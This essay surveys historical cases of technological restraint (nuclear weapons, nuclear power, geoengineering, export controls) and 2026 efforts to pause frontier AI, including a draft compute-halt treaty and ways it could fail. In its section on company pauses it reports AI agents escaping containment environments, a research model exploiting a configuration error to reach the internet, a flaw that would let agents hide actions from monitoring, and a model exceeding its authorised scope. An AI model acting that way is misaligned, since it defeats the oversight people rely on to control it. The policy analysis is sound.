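The physics of explosions made such a weapon inefficient. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the bomb's energy, so one 10,000-megaton bomb destroys about 464 times the area that a one-megaton bomb does. Ten thousand separate one-megaton bombs could destroy more than 20 times as much area as the single large bomb, using the same total energy. As missiles became more accurate, generals had even less use for huge warheads.

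### Can people uninvent a weapon?

In "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Anyone can read the physics, they argued, but designers also depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that people acquire by working alongside others and cannot fully write down. For example, a designer has to sense when a computer simulation is wrong. If governments stopped designing and testing weapons and the designers retired without successors, much of this skill would disappear. A later generation could recover it, but only by doing something close to inventing the bomb again.

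MacKenzie and Spinardi based the argument partly on how hard each country had found the work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, first expected to need about 100 people but ended up with thousands. Britain began its own project in 1947 with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it did not test a bomb until 1952. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American design, obtained by spies, but still needed four years after the war to produce a bomb. These delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because both countries spent much of the time building reactors and making plutonium, and the shortage of material would have held them up however skilled their scientists were.

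A later American case better isolates the role of skill. In the 2000s the government wanted to refurbish an old type of warhead and needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. Few of the people who had made it were left, and their records were incomplete. The new batches failed until engineers discovered that an impurity in the old process had been essential. Solving the problem took more than a year and cost tens of millions of dollars.

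Some evidence points the other way. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information. Three of them produced a credible design in under three years. They didn't have to build it, so the experiment tested only whether they could design a bomb on paper.

Uninvention therefore adds to the time a country would need to resume, making renunciation more stable but not permanent. Training a frontier AI model also takes tacit skill, and a long halt would probably scatter the teams that have it. But people who could never have trained a model can run a copy of it, so uninventing AI would also require finding and deleting the copies.

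### Power stations and a balloon

Civil nuclear power shows how far voters and regulators can hold back a technology that is already in use. In a November 1978 referendum, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters opposed starting the finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, and Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. France, with similar technology and incomes, gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors.

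AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examines nuclear power in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* as one of three technologies that people held back despite their value. The paper estimates that forgoing nuclear power loses some countries tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, since coal smoke kills people. It attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety rules, but this is disputed, since high interest rates and badly managed projects also made reactors expensive. Its account of what followed is more persuasive. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut costs by a fairly constant fraction. When countries built fewer plants, engineers lost the chance to learn how to build them cheaply, so the plants stayed expensive and fewer people wanted them. Restricting a technology's use can therefore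 slow its development too.

Austria built a coal-fired plant near Zwentendorf, which fits Barnett and colleagues' explanation that nuclear power had substitutes. The same explanation implies that opposition may weaken when demand for electricity outstrips the cheap alternatives. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's best-known nuclear accident, so that the reactor could reopen and offset the power used by the company's data centres.

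Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts, it might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year for a thousandth of that amount. Yet scientists have done almost no outdoor experiments. The best-known proposal was SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, in which Harvard scientists planned to release up to about two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon. They arranged to test the balloon in northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

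The chalk would have harmed nobody, but opponents feared that the experiment would make geoengineering seem acceptable and weaken the case for cutting emissions. AI Impacts points out that the wider argument is circular, because people oppose experiments until the method is shown to be safe, and nobody can show that without experiments. Scientists had long discouraged even writing about geoengineering. After a prominent researcher broke this taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

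SCoPEx is weak evidence that people can resist a powerful temptation. The benefits of a cooler planet would go to everyone, so Harvard gave up a research project rather than a large profit. The campaigners also stopped only one team in one place. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, released small balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022 without seeking permission, and Mexico responded by announcing a ban. Another start-up, Stardust, said in 2025 that it had raised $60 million to develop its own particles. As with embryo editing, private investors can pay for work that universities have dropped.

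### Controls that failed

The three controls that Barnett and colleagues cite, on printing, machinery and encryption, failed to different degrees.

In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters attacking the Catholic Mass, Francis I of France banned all printing, but he gave up the ban within weeks. Later French censors controlled printers in Paris better than they controlled the supply of books, because printers in Geneva and Amsterdam supplied what the French could not print. In the Ottoman Empire, hardly any Muslims printed books in Turkish or Arabic until 1727, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians used to attribute this to a sultan's ban, but the evidence for one is thin, and readers may simply have preferred manuscripts.

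Britain forbade skilled workers to emigrate from 1719 and began to ban exports of textile machinery in 1774. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the mill's spinning machines largely from memory. He succeeded in Rhode Island in late 1790, about 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the original. Americans had tried to copy such machines before, but failed because they had nobody who understood them. The British were right that the skill mattered more than the drawings, but they could not search every passenger. Parliament let artisans leave in 1824 and freed machinery exports in 1843.

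The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The government gave up most of the restrictions in 2000. Until then, American companies had sold foreigners deliberately weakened products. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys those products used, and that attackers could exploit them. The controls affected the encryption ordinary people used, even though anyone determined to have strong encryption could still get it.

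In all three cases, one government tried to contain something that many people wanted and could reproduce abroad with modest means. Few firms could reproduce advanced AI chips that way.

### Unprofitable, or declined?

Maas's catalogue of about 160 possible cases of technological restraint is the largest such collection. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet computer network like the internet, French trains that rode on a cushion of air, and a plan to surround the Earth with half a billion copper needles for radio communication.

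Many of these technologies may not have been worth having. A nuclear aircraft needed heavy shielding for its crew, and missiles did its job better. Communication satellites made the copper needles unnecessary. The batteries in early twentieth-century electric cars stored very little energy for their weight, which seems enough to explain why American drivers rejected the cars, though Maas suggests they did so partly because they thought petrol cars more masculine.

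Maas admits in Verfassungsblog that some decision-makers judged a technology unworkable or too expensive. He replies that when a state turns down a promising weapon because of its dangers, later writers wrongly assume that the weapon would never have worked. Some refusals may also have left no record. Both points are fair, and they mean that nobody knows how common restraint is. A list of 160 cases cannot give a rate without a count of all the technologies that people could have pursued.

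AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, which requires that somebody expected to gain substantial value from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. Besides nuclear power and geoengineering, the group studied human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Regulators had little reason to allow them, since officials take the blame when something they approve goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. But AI Impacts concedes that a vaccine company might not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier, and says the biggest reason to doubt its cases is this uncertainty about who would have gained.

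The group's founder draws a broader conclusion in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), arguing that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators also banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Penicillin was delayed by neglect rather than restraint, but the delay counts against the idea that people cannot resist developing a valuable technology.

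A fair test for restraint has three conditions. The technology must have been feasible with means that people had or could soon have obtained. It must have been attractive to somebody able to build it, judging by what they said or spent before the decision. And they must have declined it when they could have gone on and nobody forced them to stop.

| Case | Feasible | Attractive | Declined by choice |
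|---|---|---|---|
| Teller's 10,000-megaton bomb | Probably | Hardly, since smaller bombs did more damage | Yes, but at little cost |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, after trials at sea | Partly, since nuclear weapons served most of the same purposes | Yes, by the president |
| Swedish nuclear weapons, 1960s | Yes, within some years | Yes, to the armed forces at first | Yes, by the government |
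| Austrian nuclear power, 1978 | Yes, in a finished plant | Yes, to the government and industry | Yes, by referendum |

Teller's bomb fails the test, as many of Maas's candidates probably would. Sweden is the most instructive case. Its supreme commander publicly recommended nuclear weapons in 1954, and its scientists had worked on them for years. But women in the governing party campaigned against the weapons, and officers began to realize that paying for them would mean giving up aircraft and ships. Although Sweden was neutral, its leaders could expect the United States to resist a Soviet attack on it. The government signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

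In each of the three cases that pass, people had an alternative: nuclear deterrence, American power or coal. That supports the rule in the Mechanize essay that attempts to prevent a technology fail when nothing can replace it. But American protection could not do what a Swedish bomb would have done, and it replaced the bomb only because it met the underlying need for security against the Soviet Union. Whether a technology is irreplaceable therefore depends partly on what other states offer, which diplomacy can change.

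Partial restraint also reduced risk in these cases. A country that builds half as many reactors roughly halves its risk, and a world with nine nuclear powers is safer than one with 25. AI Impacts warns that this may not be true of AI if a single powerful system could endanger the whole world.

### The nuclear analogy for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear precedents to AI. They cover the early years of fission, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison say that AI, unlike the bomb, has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. They add that no event has yet united governments about AI as the destruction of Hiroshima did about the bomb.

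Hatz accepts these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful. In her view, it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals respectable because serious people once made similar ones. Her conclusion partly follows from her choice of works, since she included only those that looked to the nuclear domain for insights about AI. Writers who thought it had none to offer would mostly be missing.

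The researchers Hatz reviews draw different lessons from wartime secrecy. In an earlier study, Katja Grace judged that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success but probably helped to prepare the later censorship. According to Hatz, Ord (2022) stresses in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that spies got through the strict security at Los Alamos, and concludes that an AI project could not count on a long lead over its rivals in which to make its system safe.

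There is more agreement about the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand its nuclear technology to an international body that would control all dangerous work. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one study that Hatz cites, Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only in the 1960s, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. By this reasoning, a country that is behind in AI will not sign an agreement that would keep it behind, so the leading country would have to offer it something in return.

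## Attempts to slow AI, and what a halt would require

Nobody has ever banned AI research, but the field has slowed before. Twice in its early decades, a branch of it lost most of its support for ten years or more after funders stopped believing that it worked.

### Two slowdowns that nobody meant as restraint

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort simple patterns. The US Navy paid for much of his work. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that simple perceptrons could not do certain tasks efficiently, such as telling whether a drawing is all in one piece. They also guessed that networks with more layers would be no more fruitful. Funders and students mostly preferred the rival, rule-based approach. Neural networks became popular again only in the mid-1980s, when David Rumelhart,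 Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well backpropagation could train networks with several layers.

The book may get too much of the blame. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, argued that neural networks were already losing ground before it appeared.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and published his report in 1973. He thought that methods which worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. In 1983 the government resumed large-scale funding with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million, mainly because Japan had announced a plan to build a new generation of intelligent computers.

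Both episodes count against the idea that AI advances on its own. They are weaker evidence about deliberate restraint, because it is easy to give up a technology that doesn't seem to work, and today's investors believe AI works. More money in the 1970s might also have achieved little without suitable chips. The British case gives some support to the argument from rivalry, since American laboratories carried on throughout and Britain ended its slowdown in response to a foreign competitor's plans.

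### Letters and promises

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no laboratory is known to have paused because of it. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months, but apparently only because nobody had one ready.

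In October 2025 the institute published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence. The prohibition had no end date and would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement. No company stopped work in response.

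The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change had no immediate effect on research, training or release, but it removed a commitment that might have slowed all three.

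In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies joined the calls for a slowdown with a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI leaders said they supported pacing the technology's advance. Engineers who cannot stop a project themselves can still press the people who can, though the letter did not stop any training. Pauses began within weeks of the letter, but their more immediate cause was a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them.

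### Pauses inside the companies

OpenAI announced a partial pause on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI later said that for two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

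On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he thought a slower pace worthwhile only if companies used the time to improve their security, their training and testing methods, and their understanding of what happens inside a model. He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further.

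The essay did not itself delay anything. But eight days later, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that both resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access before restarting.

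OpenAI used the short, eleven-day pause to look for faults. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company says it fixed. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The company itself decided when the pause began, what it was for and when it had achieved enough.

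Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision restricted public release but left the company free to keep learning from the model.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training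 To Boost Safety and Security*. It now waits 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent that day, though they were also recovering from a fall the week before.

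The delay looks smaller when compared with how much the company has sped up. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, if Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks out of 26, it would still achieve in the other 20 weeks what would have taken 40 at its old pace. It has not stopped all progress, since it can keep refining its existing models while the next one is delayed.

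In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and in November it delayed a major training run, so a company's promises seem to be a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic and OpenAI now also each name a condition for stopping altogether. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Each company would judge for itself whether its condition had been met.

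### Limits that companies want from others

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Altman and Brockman want the industry to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

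They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. Developers can get around a limit on computing power by training more efficiently, but they can't get around a limit on perplexity that way. However, nobody knows a model's score until training is under way, and then only the developer can easily calculate it.

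Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people doesn't say who would check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step.

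Amodei wants Congress to set the limits. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he would let the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, a law would bind competitors whether or not they trust each other, but it would not bind companies in other countries.

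### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has refused to slow AI. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" the technology. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on training. At a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

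The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. In September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular discussions that were to start by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the Shenzhen summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This limits military use of AI but not its development. In its account of the summit, China also promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

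Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. US law may change sooner. The Business Times reports that safety legislation has become more likely because the public is worried and Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections.

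| Date | Event | What it slowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Nothing known | – |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Nothing known | – |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Nothing | – |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing directly | – |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's first pause | Part of training | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
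| August 2026 | Anthropic's partial pause | Riskier training and some outside tests | Several weeks for the training |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Nothing directly | – |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI's second pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | No new date in the first reports |
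| September to November 2026 | American accord and talks with China | Nothing known | – |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's waiting period | Use of new models in research | 14 days for each |

Every measure in the table that slowed anything was a company's decision about its own models, and none is known to have stopped all of a laboratory's research. These decisions show that a frontier company can stop a training run within days and survive commercially, but not that competitors would all stop together or that any of them would stay stopped for years.

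### What a halt would have to control

Training a frontier model requires advanced chips, a data centre, efficient algorithms and skilled researchers. A government that wanted to halt development could restrict any of these. Chips are the easiest to locate because a handful of factories make nearly all of them, using machines and memory from a few suppliers.

The most detailed plan for a halt is a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until scientists can make it safe, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

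The treaty sets limits on training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may do as they like.

The treaty's upper limit on training is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could still use existing models.

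To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. The treaty forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running day and night at half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper one in four years. The rule therefore lets small laboratories experiment but makes it very slow for them to train a large model in secret.

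Inspectors would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory declarations, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Inspectors would then check whether each site was training a new model or only running an existing one. At first they would need physical access, but the authors hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do much of the checking.

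Algorithms are harder to control because they are ideas. The treaty would ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Officials would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The ban conflicts with the autonomy of science more than any other part of the plan. It also depends on officials recognising dangerous research in advance, which biologists and their funders have found difficult.

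The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to join, and as a last resort would disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues think the pause has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, even a pause by two countries would delay progress beyond the present frontier for much longer than any pause so far has.

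They believe the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not exist. They also list its drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and investors would lose money.

Existing chip controls have a different purpose, which is to keep the United States ahead of China. In November the United States tightened them again, partly by limiting Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. Congress is considering three bills, all supported by Anthropic and OpenAI, that would track chips sold abroad more closely, further restrict chipmaking machines, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

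These controls may slow China, but not the American companies at the frontier. Tracking would help a future treaty by showing inspectors where more of the chips were, but the sales bans could make one harder to reach. China threatened countermeasures after the November restrictions, and the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan suggests that a country will not readily sign an agreement that keeps it behind. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety and maintain the export controls. He may get both if the cooperation does not involve chips, but a joint limit on training would probably require a bargain over them.

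### How the controls could stop working

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks how long governments will remain able to carry out a plan like this. He co-authored the draft treaty and is not the Barnett of Mechanize. He describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to halt AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. His argument applies the Collingridge dilemma to restraint itself, because the controls are easiest to impose now, before anybody knows whether they are necessary.

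Most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but smaller countries are buying chips quickly and smugglers move others without records. Even if inspectors enforcing a halt missed only a small share of the chips, those could be enough to train a frontier model. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors found 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would still be missing, and Peter Barnett says a frontier model may take between 10,000 and 100,000 to train. The owners of the missing chips would have to gather them in one place or link them together. Governments might also refuse to let rivals inspect chips at military sites.

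**Distributed training.** Training AI on scattered chips is getting easier. Developers normally keep chips together because the chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, but researchers at frontier companies and elsewhere keep publishing ways to reduce that traffic. Someone who could link 100 of the treaty's permitted clusters without losing speed would need about $50 million worth of chips and would reach the prohibited level of training in two weeks. Governments could respond by shrinking the permitted clusters, limiting their memory or asking internet providers to look for the traffic, but each of these measures would make the rules more intrusive.

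**Efficiency gains.** Better algorithms and data reduce the computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. How long a fixed limit on computing power would last depends heavily on the actual rate. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now at the low estimate and 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the high one.

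| Yearly efficiency gain | Falls to the treaty's upper limit after | Within a year's work for 16 H100s after | Falls to the lower limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.5 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 2.6 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

The 1.5 in the top row is an invented figure for a world where the ban on research works fairly well. Without such a ban, limits on chips could support a pause of a year or two but not a halt lasting decades. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would then have to monitor more and more ordinary computers. Much of the past gain may have come from experiments on large clusters, in which case a limit on training would itself slow the gains, though nobody has measured by how much.

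**Automated research.** The treaty lets people run existing models, which is safe only while those models cannot do much AI research. Once they can, an owner of permitted chips could use them to find better algorithms without training a large model, and interviews with human scientists would reveal little about it. This change has already begun, and METR's researchers attributed much of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. Amodei proposed a waiting period to slow the same process.

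Peter Barnett considers training a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and thinks restraint would become even harder if somebody published or stole its weights. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it may take only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Nobody knows how a company could prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Without that proof, inspectors would have to watch every cluster able to run the model, a much larger job than watching the few that could train it.

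He acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution, but most of his recommendations are modest. He wants governments to record where chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He also recommends research into monitoring, compulsory reports on what new models can do, and talks with China. None of these measures would halt AI, and most would be useful to a government that only wanted to slow it or enforce its export controls.

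The paper describes how a halt based on limiting computing power could fail. Governments might also restrain AI through liability law, licences or control of electricity supplies, which would weaken in different ways. Several of the political obstacles the paper identifies could also become easier to overcome. It rates states' refusal to accept inspection as reversible, and cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

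### Objections and replies

Sceptics doubt that inspectors could catch a government determined to cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. But that treaty had no inspectors, and a germ laboratory is much easier to hide than a large data centre. Few people can advance frontier AI, so others might also notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. Inspectors would not have to be perfect, since in the race models a moderate chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. These arguments are convincing while dangerous models require large data centres, but become less so with each efficiency gain in the efficiency table.

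In her 2022 essay on slowing AI, Katja Grace gives another answer to the fear of evasion, arguing that a slowdown need not begin with a treaty that binds everyone. Researchers can choose other projects, companies can hold back results and governments can regulate, and each may delay AI somewhat. She also found it odd that people who hoped to make superhuman AI safe, an unsolved technical problem, dismissed slowing it down as too ambitious. Her argument is a good reply to people who reject slowing AI because a complete halt looks impossible, but it helps supporters of a long halt less, because they need nearly everyone to comply.

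A halt would also delay benefits, including medical treatments. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, and would save more lives than that only if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.07 points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent and that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, or one percentage point, should favour the delay even on the generous assumption, while someone who thinks the risk is tiny should not. This calculation leaves out future generations, and nobody has measured how much a year's research would reduce the risk.

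Others fear the authorities that would enforce a halt. Under the draft treaty, two governments would decide who could use large numbers of chips and which research was legal, and the proposal acknowledges that authoritarians could exploit this. Critics of Amodei's milder proposals worry that established companies would gain influence over the rules and use them to keep out competitors. Supporters of restraint answer that AI development is already concentrated in a few companies and that a government with superintelligence could dominate everyone else. This is a reason to fear unrestricted development as well as a powerful regulator. The danger from a regulator depends on details such as whether courts can review its decisions and whether its powers expire unless legislators renew them. A rule that covers only the largest training runs gives officials much less power than one that covers research.

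A pause could also make the following years more dangerous. If chip production and algorithm research continue while training stops, developers can make a sudden leap when training resumes, known in the field as an overhang. Suppose companies would normally quadruple the computing power used for their largest models each year. After a two-year pause, they could jump to 16 times as much, and safety researchers would have no intermediate models to study. Deep learning offers a rough precedent. Graphics processors improved for years while few people trained neural networks on them, and progress was very fast once many did.

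Governments could reduce this danger by controlling how a pause ends. If they let the limit rise fourfold each year after the restart, developers would take the same steps as before, but two years later. MIRI's treaty goes further by restricting research and tracking new chips during the halt. But controlling the restart requires controls that outlast the pause, when companies have the most unused computing power and the strongest reason to use it. If a company pauses alone, its rivals keep advancing, and it may feel pressed to cut corners when it returns.
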